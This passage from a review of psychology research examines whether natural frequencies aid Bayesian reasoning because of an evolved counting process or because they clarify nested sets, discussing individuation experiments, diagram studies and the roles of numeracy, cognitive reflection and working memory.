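Converting to counts made almost no difference to success among people who did not describe the sets. Among people who did, it was associated with a success rate 26 points higher. The partitive wording made both habits more common, with 24% of people describing the sets, against 10% with the standard wording, and 21% converting to counts, against 12%. After Dewitt and colleagues controlled for both habits, the wording no longer predicted success.

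This partly supports both sides. Hoffrage and his colleagues had suggested that clarifying the sets in the wording leads people to construct natural frequencies themselves, and some participants did. Most of them chose 100 women, which leaves the arithmetic unchanged, since 10% becomes 10. Dewitt and colleagues tentatively suggest that a percentage is hard to picture unless it is a percentage of something, and that people can divide up 100 imagined women. But more than half of those who described the sets without any counts also solved the problem, so counts are not necessary. A few people solved it without counts or sets. One of them added a 10% chance of cancer to a 9% chance of a false alarm to get a 19% chance of a positive test, then reached the correct answer of 10/19.

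The most common error with the standard wording, in 21.7% of answers, was to subtract the false-alarm rate from 100%, so that a rate of 15% led to an answer of 85%. In almost half of these cases, people's written thoughts showed that they had taken "15% of women without cancer test positive" to mean that 15% of positive results are wrong. If that were true, 85% would be the right answer. The partitive wording makes clear that the 15% is a share of the healthy women, and with it the error fell to 5.5%. This is the most direct evidence that the wording works as Macchi intended.

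The partitive wording did not help with the later steps of the calculation. More people took the right share of each group, but among those who did, the proportion who went on to add the two results and divide was no larger. Dewitt and colleagues suggest that these later steps depend on a different grouping. To work out how many healthy women test positive, people have to divide the women by disease first. To see what to do with that number, they have to put all the women who test positive together, sick and healthy, and see the sick ones as a part of that group. The partitive wording shows only the first grouping. Girotto and Gonzalez's two-step question asks directly for the second, and Dewitt and colleagues propose combining the wording with the question.

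### How far to trust what people report

All of these findings rest on people's accounts of their own thinking, which vary in quality. The students in Slovakia rated their thinking after they had finished, on scales the researchers had labelled. Someone who had just solved a problem by adding up groups of applicants could easily agree that it was about "sets" without having thought so at the time. The researchers themselves recommended measuring people's thinking while it happens. Dewitt and colleagues came closer to this, since their participants explained their thinking in their own words before submitting an answer, although they could still have worked out the answer first and explained it afterwards.

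Written thoughts are also incomplete. The coders gave no credit for formulas, so a person who wrote only "15% of 90%, that is 13.5%" did not count as having a set representation, although it is hard to see how one would choose that multiplication without some idea of the groups. The 397 people in the top row of the table therefore include some whose thinking is unknown. The 80% in the bottom row is also less impressive than it looks, because anyone who writes that 15% of the 90 healthy women will test positive has already understood the first step of the solution, and so is more likely to finish it than someone who has not. With the partitive wording, these people may also have been copying the text, though Dewitt and colleagues found the same association with the standard wording, which has no such sentence.

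For these reasons, experiments that change the problem or the person's preparation are better evidence about causes than the reports are. Macchi's wording, Sloman's clearer question and the warm-up exercises all raised success without providing any natural frequencies. The reports do show that some people supply the frequencies for themselves, which none of those experiments could have prevented. Training is another way to test which habit leads to success. In *How to train your Bayesian*, Sirota, Kostovičová and Vallée-Tourangeau (2015) used it to argue that people learn a new view of the problem, not a new format for its numbers.

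## Does it matter whether the problem is about whole, countable things?

Another way to separate the two accounts is to keep the arithmetic the same and change what the numbers count. On the ecological rationality account, the mind is adapted to count things as it meets them, and for most of human history these were animals, fruit, people and events. People should therefore reason better about whole objects than about arbitrary parts of objects, even if the sets are equally clear. Pictures of separate objects should also help more than pictures that show only how the groups fit together. On the nested-sets account, neither whole objects nor pictures of them should help by themselves. Half-objects should work as well as whole ones if the reader can see which halves belong to which group, and a realistic drawing of a woman should help no more than a dot, since it shows no more about the groups.

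### Candy canes and their ends

Brase, Cosmides and Tooby (1998), in *Individuation, Counting, and Statistical Inference*, started from the observation that people must divide the world into separate things before they can count, a process they call individuation. Developmental psychologists had found that children prefer some ways of doing this to others. Babies treat any surface that holds together, has a boundary and moves as a unit as one object. Toddlers count teddy bears but not the ears on them, though they do count parts that have come off an object. From these findings, Brase and colleagues derived the individuation hypothesis, that the mind's system for working out frequencies is better suited to whole objects than to arbitrary parts, sides or views of them.

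The hypothesis offers an explanation for why most people get a famous puzzle wrong. A hat contains three cards, one red on both sides, one white on both sides, and one red on one side and white on the other. Someone draws a card and it lands with a red side up. How likely is it to be the card with two red sides? Most people answer 1/2, since two of the cards have a red side. The right answer is 2/3, because there are three red sides in the hat and two of them are on the same card. In two earlier studies, only 6% and 9% of people got this right. Solving the puzzle requires counting sides, and the side of a card is not a whole object. Brase and colleagues gave a black-and-white version to students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and 7% solved it, compared with 28% of those who got a frequency version with 30 draws instead of one.

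For their next experiment they wrote a problem that could be about either whole objects or parts. A shop has three jars of straight candy canes. The canes in one jar are all peppermint, those in another are all lemon, and each cane in the last jar is half peppermint and half lemon. You buy the same number of canes from each jar and mix them in a bag. A friend takes out a cane with her eyes closed and tastes one end, which is peppermint. What is the probability that the cane is peppermint all the way through?

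Suppose each handful has 10 canes, and the friend tastes one end of all 30. She will taste peppermint on all 10 of the peppermint canes and on about 5 of the mixed ones, so the answer is 10 out of 15, or 2/3. Bayes' theorem gives the same result, with a base rate of 1/3 for each kind of cane:

(1/3 × 1) / (1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 0) = (1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3

In the whole-object version, the last jar contains equal numbers of all-peppermint and all-lemon canes. The friend takes a peppermint cane out of the bag, and the solver has to say how likely it is to have come from the peppermint-only jar. A handful of 10 from each jar gives 10 peppermint canes from the peppermint-only jar and 5 from the mixed one, so the answer is again 2/3. The calculation is the same, except that the solver counts canes instead of ends.

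Both versions also came in a frequency form, in which the friend finds 30 peppermint ends, or 30 peppermint canes, and the solver fills in how many of them, out of how many, are of the kind in question. Each of the four versions went to 29 students. In a follow-up with 48 other students, the buyer breaks every cane in half, so that the ends become separate objects. Brase and colleagues then repeated the whole series with fish that are blue or red on each side. Students had to reason about the visible side of a fish, about whole fish from different lakes, or about fillets. The percentages of correct answers were:

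| Problem | What the solver has to count | One event | Frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards | Sides of cards | 7% | 28% |
| Candy canes | Ends of unbroken canes | 3% | 21% |
| Candy canes | Whole canes | 24% | 45% |
| Candy canes | Broken halves | 33% | 56% |
| Fish | Sides of whole fish | 7% | 36% |
| Fish | Whole fish | 26% | 50% |
| Fish | Fillets | 19% | 62% |

Students did better with whole objects in every comparison. Some gaps, such as 36% versus 50% for fish, are not reliable on their own, but the advantage of whole canes and whole fish was reliable when the researchers combined the two formats. Breaking the canes or cutting up the fish brought performance up to the level of the whole-object problems. The wrong answers also fit the hypothesis; with unbroken canes and frequencies, 21 of the 23 students who failed answered 1/2 or 1/3, the answers people get by counting canes instead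 of ends.

Frequencies helped about as much with ends and sides as with whole canes and fish, which went against the strictest version of the hypothesis. If a specialised system for frequencies could take in only whole objects, frequencies should have helped much less with ends and sides. Brase and colleagues therefore settled on a milder version, in which the frequency system can count anything but seldom receives arbitrary parts as input. Its input comes from the mental system that represents physical objects, which picks out whole objects by default.

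This change makes the experiments less useful for choosing between the accounts. If the difficulty lies in how people represent objects, it would affect any reasoning that uses those representations. Someone who solves the candy cane problem with general-purpose reasoning still has to think of the two ends of a cane as two things. The results show that people find ends hard to count, but not that a specialised frequency system does the counting.

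### Do whole objects also make the sets clearer?

The wording of the problems also changed in ways that help people see the sets. When the canes are unbroken, the friend tastes one end. When they are broken, the buyer puts all the pink halves into one jar and all the yellow halves into another before the friend picks a pink one. The pink jar then holds the whole reference class for the answer. This sorting step is a second difference between the versions, although Brase and colleagues write that the two differ only in the respect that matters to their hypothesis.

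The fillet problem goes further by stating that each fish of the blue species gives two blue fillets and each fish of the mixed species gives one blue and one red. So the solver knows that blue fish contribute twice as many blue fillets as mixed fish, which is the main thing to understand in the problem. The text about unbroken fish mentions only that the fish are blue on both sides or on one, so the solver has to work out the number of blue sides. As with the canes, the fishmonger then puts all the blue fillets in one chest. On either account, it is unsurprising that 62% of students solved this problem.

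Sorting can't explain everything, though. In the whole-cane problem nobody groups the peppermint canes together, yet students still did 21 points better than on the cane-ends problem in one format and 24 points better in the other. A supporter of nested sets could answer that a set is only as clear as its members, so people who don't think of cane ends as separate things can't think of the set of peppermint ends either. This is plausible, but it concedes part of the disagreement by making individuation one of the conditions for clear sets, and it was the ecological side that predicted which objects would cause trouble.

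The frequency versions had similar advantages. In the single-card version, the question was about one card that had landed with a given side up, while in the frequency version it was about all the cards that had landed that way. The frequency wording therefore named the reference class, much as Sloman's clearer question did. In the whole-fish problem, the frequency version also gave a definite number of fish (100 from each fisherman) and had the blue fish sorted into their own chest, while the single-event version had neither. The 24-point gain there was therefore not due to frequencies alone.

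### Circles and icons

Pictures are a more direct test because they can show the same sets with or without separate objects. An Euler diagram represents each group as a circle and puts one circle inside another when everyone in the first group also belongs to the second. If a test never misses a disease, the circle for people with the disease lies inside the circle for people who test positive, which lies inside the circle for everybody. The diagram shows no individuals to count.

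In *Frequency illusions and other fallacies*, Sloman, Over and colleagues (2003) gave 25 people a probability problem with a diagram of this kind, and 12 of them (48%) solved it. They did as well as the people who got the clearer question, and more than twice as well as those who got ordinary probabilities without a diagram. Because the group was small, the success rate in a larger group could easily be anywhere from 30% to 66%. The experiment shows that people can do well without counts, but not that circles work as well as counts.

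Cosmides and Tooby had reported a much higher figure in 1996, when 92% of students solved a frequency problem after constructing a picture of the relevant cases themselves, compared with 76% for the best version in words alone. Brase later used icon arrays, which show each case in a sample as one small symbol, to investigate whether people need to see individual cases or only the groups they belong to.

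Brase and Hill (2015), in *Good fences make for good neighbors but bad science*, describe the first of these studies, which Brase had published in 2009. All participants read the same text in the ambiguous "chances" wording, and only the picture changed. Empty circles helped much less than icon arrays, and circles with dots came in between. Since the empty and dotted circles show the same groups, the improvement from adding dots suggests that seeing individuals helps. Brase and Hill count this among the best evidence for the ecological account, which holds that pictures of objects are closer to the kind of information the mind is designed to use.

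The plain circles had a weaker effect than the diagram in Sloman's experiment because the texts were different. Sloman's participants read ordinary probabilities, which leave the groups unclear, so a diagram of the groups could add a lot. The chances wording already divides the chances into the right subgroups, so a reader who has understood it learns little more from circles. The difference in wording doesn't explain why the icons helped more than the circles.

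Supporters of nested sets explain that differently. An icon array shows how large each group is and which icons belong to it, and if the icons for all the positive tests are together, a reader can easily see what share of them stands for sick people. On this view the icons help by saving the reader a step, which requires no special talent for counting objects. A scattered array should then help much less than a neat one, even if both contain the same number of countable objects. The three studies in *Previous beliefs affect Bayesian reasoning in conditions fostering gist comprehension* fit this view. People gave more accurate estimates with icons than with natural frequencies in words, but the icons had a frame around the reference class, and the researchers suspected that the frame was responsible. Other arrangements of icons have proved less effective.

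Group size alone is unlikely to be the whole explanation. An experiment with 688 undergraduates compared five kinds of diagram, all with natural frequencies. Diagrams with areas proportional to group size had no extra benefit, while diagrams with separate, countable items seemed to have one, which gives some support to the ecological account. But Fenwick and colleagues conclude from their review of such studies that diagrams without countable items often do just as well as realistic ones, and that many diagrams of nested sets leave accuracy low. Overall, the diagram studies don't clearly favour either account.

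*Interactivity Fosters Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* reports experiments in which people worked with playing cards that stood for the cases in a problem. People did better with the cards, but further comparisons indicated that this was not only because the cards were separate and countable, or only because they made the sets explicit. Being able to move the cards around seems to have helped too, which neither account specifically predicts.

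### How realistic the icons are

Sirota, Kostovičová and Juanchich (2014), in *The effect of iconicity of visual displays on statistical reasoning*, ran two experiments with 577 people in total. They varied the symbols' iconicity, which is how closely a symbol resembles what it stands for. They argued that the ecological account predicts better reasoning with more realistic symbols, such as pictures of people instead of abstract symbols, because these look more like the individual objects that people evolved to count. They argued that the nested-sets account predicts no difference, because realism does not make the sets any clearer.

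The two experiments showed no benefit from realistic symbols. Across both, the estimated effect was slightly negative, with a log odds ratio of −0.13 (95% interval −0.53 to 0.28). If 25% of people solve a problem with abstract symbols, the estimate implies that about 23% would solve it with realistic ones, with an interval from about 16% to 31%. A large benefit is therefore very unlikely, but a gain of a few percentage points is still possible.

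Failing to find an effect is usually weak evidence that there is none, because the experiment may just have been too small to detect it. Sirota and colleagues therefore also calculated Bayes factors. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the results:

Bayes factor for no effect = p(data | no effect) / p(data | effect)

A Bayes factor of 1 means that the data are equally probable whether or not there is an effect. A value of 10 here means that they are ten times as probable if there is no effect. By the usual conventions, the 2.91 from Sirota's first experiment is weak evidence for no effect, and the 13.16 from the second is strong evidence.

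To work out the probability that realism has no effect, a reader has to combine Sirota's Bayes factors with an opinion about how plausible the effect was beforehand. For example, a positive mammogram is 80% probable for a woman with cancer and 9.6% probable for a woman without it, so it has a Bayes factor of 80 / 9.6 = 8.3 in favour of cancer. Yet a woman who tests positive has only a 7.8% chance of having cancer, because the base rate is so low. In Sirota's case, someone who thought both hypotheses equally likely would be about 74% confident that there is no effect after seeing only the first experiment, and about 93% confident after seeing only the second.

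A Bayes factor also depends on how large an effect the alternative hypothesis predicts. If the alternative allows for huge effects, ordinary results will fit it badly, and the hypothesis of no effect will look better than it would against one that predicts smaller effects. The interval from 16% to 31% doesn't depend on this choice, and it supports the same general conclusion.

Brase and Hill argue that another of Brase's experiments, from 2014, in which icons significantly improved reasoning, casts doubt on Sirota's findings. But both realistic and abstract icons helped in that experiment, so it is compatible with Sirota's results on whether realism matters. The two sets of results conflict only on whether pictures help at all, which may depend on the text. According to Fenwick and colleagues, pictures helped Sirota's participants only when they clarified relations between sets that the text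 had left unclear.

Sirota's experiments are therefore good evidence against the version of the ecological account in which the mind responds to lifelike pictures. They are weaker evidence against the individuation hypothesis. Brase and colleagues defined a whole object as something that holds together, has a boundary and moves as a unit, and a plain dot on a page already looks like a separate thing with a boundary. A supporter of the hypothesis can say that a drawing of a person is more detailed than a dot but no easier to see as an individual object. A better test would use pictures that vary in how easily people can tell the items apart while keeping the groups equally clear.

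### One person or many

Brase returned to the dispute in *What facilitates Bayesian reasoning?* (2021), which reports three studies with 653 participants. He varied whether the problem was about one person or several, and whether it came with an icon array. Participants were consistently helped to reach the right answer when the problem was about several people. Icon arrays helped only when it was about one person.

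Brase takes these results to support the ecological account. His 1998 paper with Cosmides and Tooby pointed out that nobody can observe the probability of a single event. An observer can see how many women in a group have cancer, but any one woman either has it or does not. Plural wording leads the reader to think of many cases, the kind of information the mind is supposed to be adapted to. An icon array does the same with a picture. This also explains why the arrays helped only with singular wording, since a reader who already has many women in mind gains little from a picture of them.

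The pattern rules out the idea that icon arrays help mainly by letting people read off the answer. If they did, they should have helped with both kinds of wording, because readers still have to do the arithmetic when the wording is plural. Instead, icons and plural wording both seem to change how people think about the problem, and in the same way.

But the nested-sets account explains the pattern just as easily. Plural wording usually names a group, as Macchi's partitive wording does, so changing the singular to the plural is likely to make the groups clearer too. An icon array also shows the groups. If either the words or the picture is enough to make the groups clear, a reader who has one will gain little from the other.

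Some earlier experiments separate the two features better. The Pierre problem with the two-step question and Sloman's clearer question were each about one person, yet over 40% of people solved them. So people can do well without plural wording when the sets are clear. Hardly any of Macchi's participants succeeded with frequencies in non-partitive wording, so the plural doesn't help much when the sets are unclear.

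One result is hard to explain on either account. In Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's second study, students in Konstanz did no better with group percentages than with one person's chances, even though the group percentages were about many people and named the group. Perhaps neither feature helps much when the solver still has to do all the operations on percentages, but partitive percentages, which need the same operations, did help people in later studies.

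To isolate the effect of the plural, researchers would need problems that mention many people without making the groups clearer. For instance, a problem could give each woman in a clinic an 80% chance of a positive result if she has cancer. This mentions many women but describes the test conditionally, as the standard problem does. If people did much better on it than on the version about one woman, clearer sets could not be the reason.

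## Which abilities should matter on each account, and what did the first studies find?

The experiments with candy canes, diagrams and plural wording all changed the problem, but researchers can also keep the problem the same and compare the people who solve it. This is useful because the two accounts differ on which abilities people need to benefit from natural frequencies. If the mind takes in counts through an automatic process that evolved for them, much as people recognise faces, then almost everyone should find a natural-frequency problem easy. Skill at arithmetic or careful reasoning would help with percentages, which the process can't use, but would matter little with counts. If people instead have to work out for themselves which group lies inside which, then those who are better at analysis should do better in every format.

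Fenwick and colleagues list this link to analytic ability among the predictions that distinguish the nested-sets account from its rival. But the account also allows another pattern, because Barbey and Sloman combined it with dual-process theory. On that theory, judgment comes either from fast association or from slower rule-based thinking, which uses working memory (the limited capacity to hold information in mind while using it). Percentages tend to prompt a fast answer, such as repeating the hit rate, and clearly nested groups tend to prompt slower thinking. If so, few people given percentages start the slower thinking, and analytic ability will matter mainly with natural frequencies.

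The invented percentages below show what each possibility would look like if an experimenter split the participants into two halves by ability.

| Possibility | Probability format, lower / higher ability | Natural frequencies, lower / higher ability | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| An automatic process takes in counts | 5% / 25% | 60% / 60% | −20 |
| People analyse the groups in both formats | 5% / 25% | 35% / 55% | 0 |
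| Only natural frequencies prompt the analysis | 2% / 4% | 15% / 50% | +33 |

Statisticians speak of an interaction when the effect of one thing depends on another. Here it is the difference between two gaps:

interaction = (higher − lower ability, natural frequencies) − (higher − lower ability, probabilities)

A clearly negative interaction would favour the automatic process, and a zero or positive one would favour nested sets. But a negative interaction wouldn't prove that an adapted process exists. Brase and Hill describe a "fluency hypothesis", which the psychologist Ellen Peters and her colleagues proposed for other kinds of decision. On this hypothesis, the format matters less to people who are good with numbers because they can convert any format into one that suits them. If this were true of Bayesian problems, natural frequencies would shrink the ability gap even if nobody had a special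 process for counts.

### How psychologists measure the abilities

Numeracy is skill in understanding and using numbers. The standard test in this research has 11 items. In one, the chance of getting a disease is 10%, and the person has to say how many people out of 100 will probably get it. Several items require converting between percentages and counts in this way, so the test partly measures the step that makes a hard Bayesian problem easier.

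The Cognitive Reflection Test has three items, each with an appealing wrong answer. The best-known item says that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and that the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and asks how much the ball costs. The answer that comes to mind is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The ball costs 5 cents. Psychologists use the test to measure whether people check and reject their first answer. But Sinayev and Peters (2015) point out in *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making* that the items also take numerical ability, so a low score can mean that someone didn't check or that they couldn't do the sum.

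In *The Effects of Working Memory and Probability Format on Bayesian Reasoning*, Yin, Shi and colleagues (2020) measured working memory with an operation-span task. Students judged whether equations such as 8 ÷ 2 + 3 = 7 were right while memorising a word that came with each one. A student's span was the number of words they recalled afterwards, out of 60.

Questionnaires on thinking style have no right answers. On the Rational-Experiential Inventory, people rate how well statements such as "I enjoy intellectual challenges" describe them. Scales of actively open-minded thinking measure how far people agree, for example, that one should consider evidence against one's own beliefs. These scores show how people like to think, or say they do, which may differ from how well they reason. Some studies add Raven's matrices, an intelligence test in which people pick the missing piece of a pattern.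 The test contains no numbers, so if its scores predict success on probability problems, the reason can't be that both require arithmetic.

### Selective universities and payment

The first evidence about ability came from comparing groups of students. Brase, Fiddick and Harries (2006) examined whether differences between participants could explain why laboratories disagreed about the benefit of number formats. According to Brase's *How different types of participant payments alter task performance* (2009), they found that over 70% of participants from top national universities who were paid a flat fee reasoned correctly. Success was about 20 percentage points lower in less favourable conditions.

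Brase and Hill report that students who took part for a course did worse than students who were paid and, separately, that students at more selective universities generally did better than students elsewhere. Brase later found that paying for each correct answer raised success more than a flat fee did. This helps explain why Cosmides and Tooby's paid students at Stanford did so much better than the students Sloman and colleagues tested in class at Brown.

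An automatic process shouldn't depend on payment, so these results are some evidence that the process isn't automatic. But students at selective universities differ from others in schooling and motivation as well as ability, and across the studies participants did better with natural frequencies, regardless of their background or what reward they received.

### Numeracy

In an experiment published in 2006, Bramwell, West and Salmon asked obstetricians, midwives, pregnant women and the women's companions to interpret a prenatal test. Natural frequencies helped only the obstetricians. Chapman and Liu suspected that numeracy was the reason. In *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning* (2009), they gave 346 college students (342 according to their abstract) two problems and the 11-item numeracy test. Each student solved one problem in probabilities and the other in natural frequencies.

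The medical problem came from Bramwell's study. Of 10,000 babies, 100 have Down's syndrome, and 90 of those 100 test positive, as do 99 of the other 9,900. The answer is 90 out of 189, or 48%. In the other problem, 100 of 10,000 car trips end in an accident. The driver was drunk in 55 of those 100 trips and in 500 of the 9,900 others, so 55 out of 555 trips with a drunk driver, or 10%, end in an accident. Chapman and Liu divided the students into 190 with higher numeracy, who got at least 9 of the 11 items right, and 156 with lower numeracy. The percentages of correct answers were:

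| Group and problem | Probability format | Natural frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Higher numeracy, medical | 1% | 27% |
| Higher numeracy, car | 7% | 31% |
| Lower numeracy, medical | 0% | 7% |
| Lower numeracy, car | 1% | 10% |

Averaged over the two problems, natural frequencies raised success by about 25 percentage points among the more numerate students and by about 8 among the others. The gap between the two groups grew from about 3 or 4 points with probabilities to about 20 with natural frequencies, whereas an automatic process would have narrowed it. More than 90% of the less numerate students failed even with natural frequencies, and Chapman and Liu concluded that people need a certain level of numeracy before the format can help them.

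A common wrong answer to the frequency version of the car problem was 55 out of 10,000. These students had the right numerator but compared it with all the car trips instead of only those with a drunk driver. They hadn't done any arithmetic, so their mistake was choosing the wrong reference class. Chapman and Liu suggest that less numerate people may have a poor grasp of conditional probability, or may understand it but be unable to pick the relevant numbers out of the text. Both explanations fit the nested-sets account better than an account based on an automatic process.

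Chapman and Liu also noted that Peters and colleagues had found the reverse with a different task. When adults compared hospitals by their ratio of nurses to patients, an easier way of stating the ratio helped mainly the less numerate. That task only required participants to understand a number, whereas a Bayesian problem also requires them to combine numbers, which may be what the less numerate find difficult.

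Another of Chapman and Liu's arguments is less convincing. They write that evolution shapes species, not individuals, so a benefit limited to some people is hard to reconcile with an evolutionary explanation. Brase and Hill reply that humans may have an evolved ability to use language, yet even very literate people find a college physics textbook hard to read. Solving a written word problem may likewise depend on skills learned at school.

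### Success rates near zero

When the problem was stated in probabilities, the percentages work out to about one correct answer among the 156 less numerate students and about eight among the 190 more numerate students. Chapman and Liu recognised this as a floor effect. When nearly everyone fails, ability can make very little difference, and Brase and Hill argue that this can make scores near the floor look like an interaction.

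A worked example shows how. The odds of success are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, so a 1% success rate means odds of 1 to 99. Suppose that higher numeracy always multiplies the odds by 4 and that natural frequencies always multiply them by 9. Neither effect depends on the other. If less numerate people succeed 1% of the time with probabilities, the rates are:

| | Probability format | Natural frequencies |
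|---|---|---|
| Lower numeracy | 1 to 99, or 1% | 9 to 99, or 8% |
| Higher numeracy | 4 to 99, or 4% | 36 to 99, or 27% |

These figures nearly match Chapman and Liu's. The gap between people with high and low numeracy grows from 3 points to about 18, even though numeracy has the same effect on the odds in both formats.

Chapman and Liu analysed their data with logistic regression, which works with odds, and found a reliable interaction. But the percentages they report imply an interaction in the opposite direction, with natural frequencies multiplying the odds by about 9 among the more numerate students and by about 15 among the less numerate. The regression used each student's exact numeracy score instead of dividing the students into two halves, which may explain the difference. One more correct answer from the less numerate students would also have cut the 15 to about 7. The printed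 estimate for the interaction, 0.05, lies outside its own confidence interval of 0.01 to 0.03, so at least one of those numbers is a misprint.

A floor effect can also hide an interaction. Suppose numeracy multiplies the odds by 4 with probabilities but only by 1.5 with natural frequencies, as we might expect from an automatic process. Less numerate people would go from 1% to 8% as before, and more numerate people from 4% to 12%. The numeracy gap would be about 3 points with probabilities and 4 with natural frequencies, so an experimenter looking at percentages would see no interaction.

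A percentage problem can show what ability contributes only if people can solve it. Johnson and Tubau describe one from Ayal and Beyth-Marom's experiments that took a single subtraction (100% − 92% = 8%). Nearly 80% of more numerate people and about 60% of less numerate people got it right. When participants had to give the same answer in frequencies, the figures fell to about 70% and 34%. Numeracy mattered with percentages alone, and it mattered more when participants also had to convert between formats.

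Later experiments mostly failed to replicate Chapman and Liu's interaction. In 2012 Hill and Brase used problems of varying difficulty, including Chapman and Liu's. According to Brase and Hill's review, both numeracy and natural frequencies improved performance, but neither changed the effect of the other. Garcia-Retamero and Hoffrage found the same in 2013 with doctors and patients. That year Johnson and Tubau reported an interaction for problems with long texts but not for those with short ones. Less numerate participants scored close to zero on the long problems.

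In their 2015 review, Johnson and Tubau list numeracy as a reliable predictor in Hill and Brase's study with natural frequencies but not with probabilities. This is compatible with "no interaction", because an effect can be reliable in one format and not in the other without the difference between the two being reliable. We would expect this pattern if the probability versions were too hard for almost everyone. Newer work also shows this difficulty. In *Improving patient understanding of prenatal screening tests* (2023), almost nobody solved the problems with percentages, compared with almost 30% with natural frequencies.

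### Reflection and working memory

Numeracy may simply help people with the arithmetic. Cognitive reflection fits the nested-sets account more closely, because a solver has to distrust an answer like 80% before looking for the right groups. Sirota and Juanchich (2011), in *Role of numeracy and cognitive reflection in Bayesian reasoning with natural frequencies*, measured both abilities in people who solved natural-frequency problems. Participants with higher numeracy or higher cognitive reflection did better.

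Since the bat-and-ball item also requires arithmetic, Sirota and Juanchich examined whether reflective people succeeded only because they were better with numbers. They used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one variable's effect occurs through another, and found that numeracy did not account for the effect of reflection. This is some evidence that reflection itself matters, but it isn't conclusive, because a short test measures numeracy imperfectly and the Cognitive Reflection Test could measure numerical skill that the numeracy test misses.

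Lesage, Navarrete and De Neys (2013) compared the two formats and found, as Johnson and Tubau report, that cognitive reflection predicted success with natural frequencies but not with probabilities. This seems to be the opposite of what an automatic process for counts would produce, and it fits the dual-process idea that natural frequencies prompt analysis. It also fits a floor effect, because if almost everyone fails the probability problems, scores vary too little for cognitive reflection to predict success.

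Lesage and colleagues also used a dual-task experiment, in which people solve problems while keeping something else in memory. Experimenters often use this method to test whether a mental process is automatic, since an automatic process should continue while the person is busy. It also gives better evidence about causes than test scores do, because the experimenter decides who gets the extra load, whereas people with high scores may also be better educated or more motivated. Lesage and colleagues concluded that people need general mental resources to solve Bayesian problems, even with natural frequencies.

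Yin and colleagues extended this work with Chinese college students. In their first experiment, 72 students solved five problems each. The 36 with a high working-memory span did reliably better with natural frequencies than with probabilities. The difference wasn't reliable among the 36 with a low span, though chance would produce a gap that large only about 9% of the time. With about 18 students for each combination of span and format, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. The groups were also closer in ability than "high" and "low" might imply. The low group recalled 44 of the 60 words on average, compared with 54 in the high group. Yin and colleagues had already excluded 48 of the original 120 students for interrupting the experiment or judging too many equations wrongly.

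The second experiment had 124 students, some of whom had to remember a string of letters such as AGRCWO while they reasoned. Those under a heavy load had to recall the letters afterwards, while those under a light load only had to recognise them. Natural frequencies helped students with no load or a light one, but not those with a heavy load. A floor effect can't reconcile this result with the automatic version, since the benefit would vanish only if success with natural frequencies fell. Remembering the letters evidently took up some mental capacity that people need to use the counts.

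### Sirota, Juanchich and Hagmayer's two experiments

In *Ecological rationality or nested sets?*, Sirota, Juanchich and Hagmayer (2014) tried to decide between the accounts by measuring individual differences. They first turned each account into a claim about mental processes. In their version of the ecological account, evolution made it easy for people to process natural frequencies automatically. In their version of the nested-sets account, people process the nested sets analytically.

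The first experiment built on the individuation hypothesis, the idea that people's sense of frequency works better with whole objects, such as candy canes, than with arbitrary parts, such as the ends of the canes. If an automatic process handles whole objects, people should have to think a problem through only when it involves parts, so cognitive reflection should predict success better with parts than with whole objects. Sirota and colleagues found that it predicted success equally well with both, so whole objects did not seem to reduce the thinking required.

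This is evidence against a process that handles whole objects automatically. It is weaker evidence against the milder version that Brase, Cosmides and Tooby settled on, in which the frequency system can also count parts. On that version, people could need reflection for both kinds of problem.

In the second experiment Sirota and colleagues compared single-event probabilities with natural frequencies and related success to cognitive ability and thinking style. They report that both predicted performance in both formats. Johnson and Tubau's list of results for the paper is more detailed:

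| Measure | Predicted success with probabilities? | Predicted success with natural frequencies? |
|---|---|---|
| Raven's matrices | yes | yes |
| Preference for rational thinking | yes | yes |
| Actively open-minded thinking | no | no |
| Cognitive Reflection Test | no | yes |

The right-hand column is the stronger evidence against automatic processing. Intelligence, a preference for rational thinking and cognitive reflection all predicted who would solve problems that required one addition and one division. Because these measures indicate analytical processing, Sirota and colleagues concluded that their findings supported the nested-sets account more strongly.

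The results in the left-hand column are less clear. A simple nested-sets account predicts that reflection should matter in every format, but reflection did not predict success with probabilities, just as in Lesage's study. Besides the floor effect, Johnson and Tubau suggest that reflection is of little use to people who don't know how to combine the three percentages, even if they doubt that the answer is 80%. The result for preferred thinking style is also uncertain. McNair and Feeney found that performance on probability problems was linked to Raven's matrices but not to the Rational-Experiential Inventory.

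### Who believes in an automatic process?

Sirota and colleagues' inference is sound. If natural frequencies worked automatically, success with them shouldn't depend on intelligence and reflection, but it does. This counts against the ecological rationality account only if its supporters claim that the process is automatic.

Johnson and Tubau attribute that claim to Cosmides and Tooby, who proposed a specialised mental module for frequencies. Johnson and Tubau distinguish it from Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's main claim that natural frequencies reduce the computation a solver has to do. Even Cosmides and Tooby's hypothesis, as Fenwick and colleagues quote it, is that some of the mind's reasoning mechanisms take in frequencies and produce frequencies, which leaves open how much effort the reasoning takes.

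Gigerenzer's later writing makes the automatic reading even less plausible. He describes the mind as an "adaptive toolbox" of simple rules that people select to suit the task. Choosing a rule and applying it to a written text can take attention and skill. Gaissmaier, Straubinger and Funder (2007) also defend an ecological explanation in *Ecologically structured information*, in which the mind is prepared for information with a certain structure. They see no need to assume separate fast and slow systems of thought, so their explanation does not divide problems into automatic and effortful ones.

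Brase rejects the automatic version. He and Hill trace it to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, for whom a mental module is sealed off from the rest of the mind, and they write that no prominent school of evolutionary psychology accepts this idea. They compare mental modules to computer programs. A spreadsheet handles numbers better than a word processor does, and it is still a specialised program even if it slows down when the computer is full of music files or stops when the battery dies. Similarly, a specialised process for frequencies might need working memory that other tasks also use. Pietraszewski and Wertz (2021) also complain that psychologists keep confusing Fodor's modules with the functional specialisation that evolutionary psychologists mean. They report a common suspicion that, with this reply, evolutionary psychologists have retreated to a claim so weak that it applies to everything.

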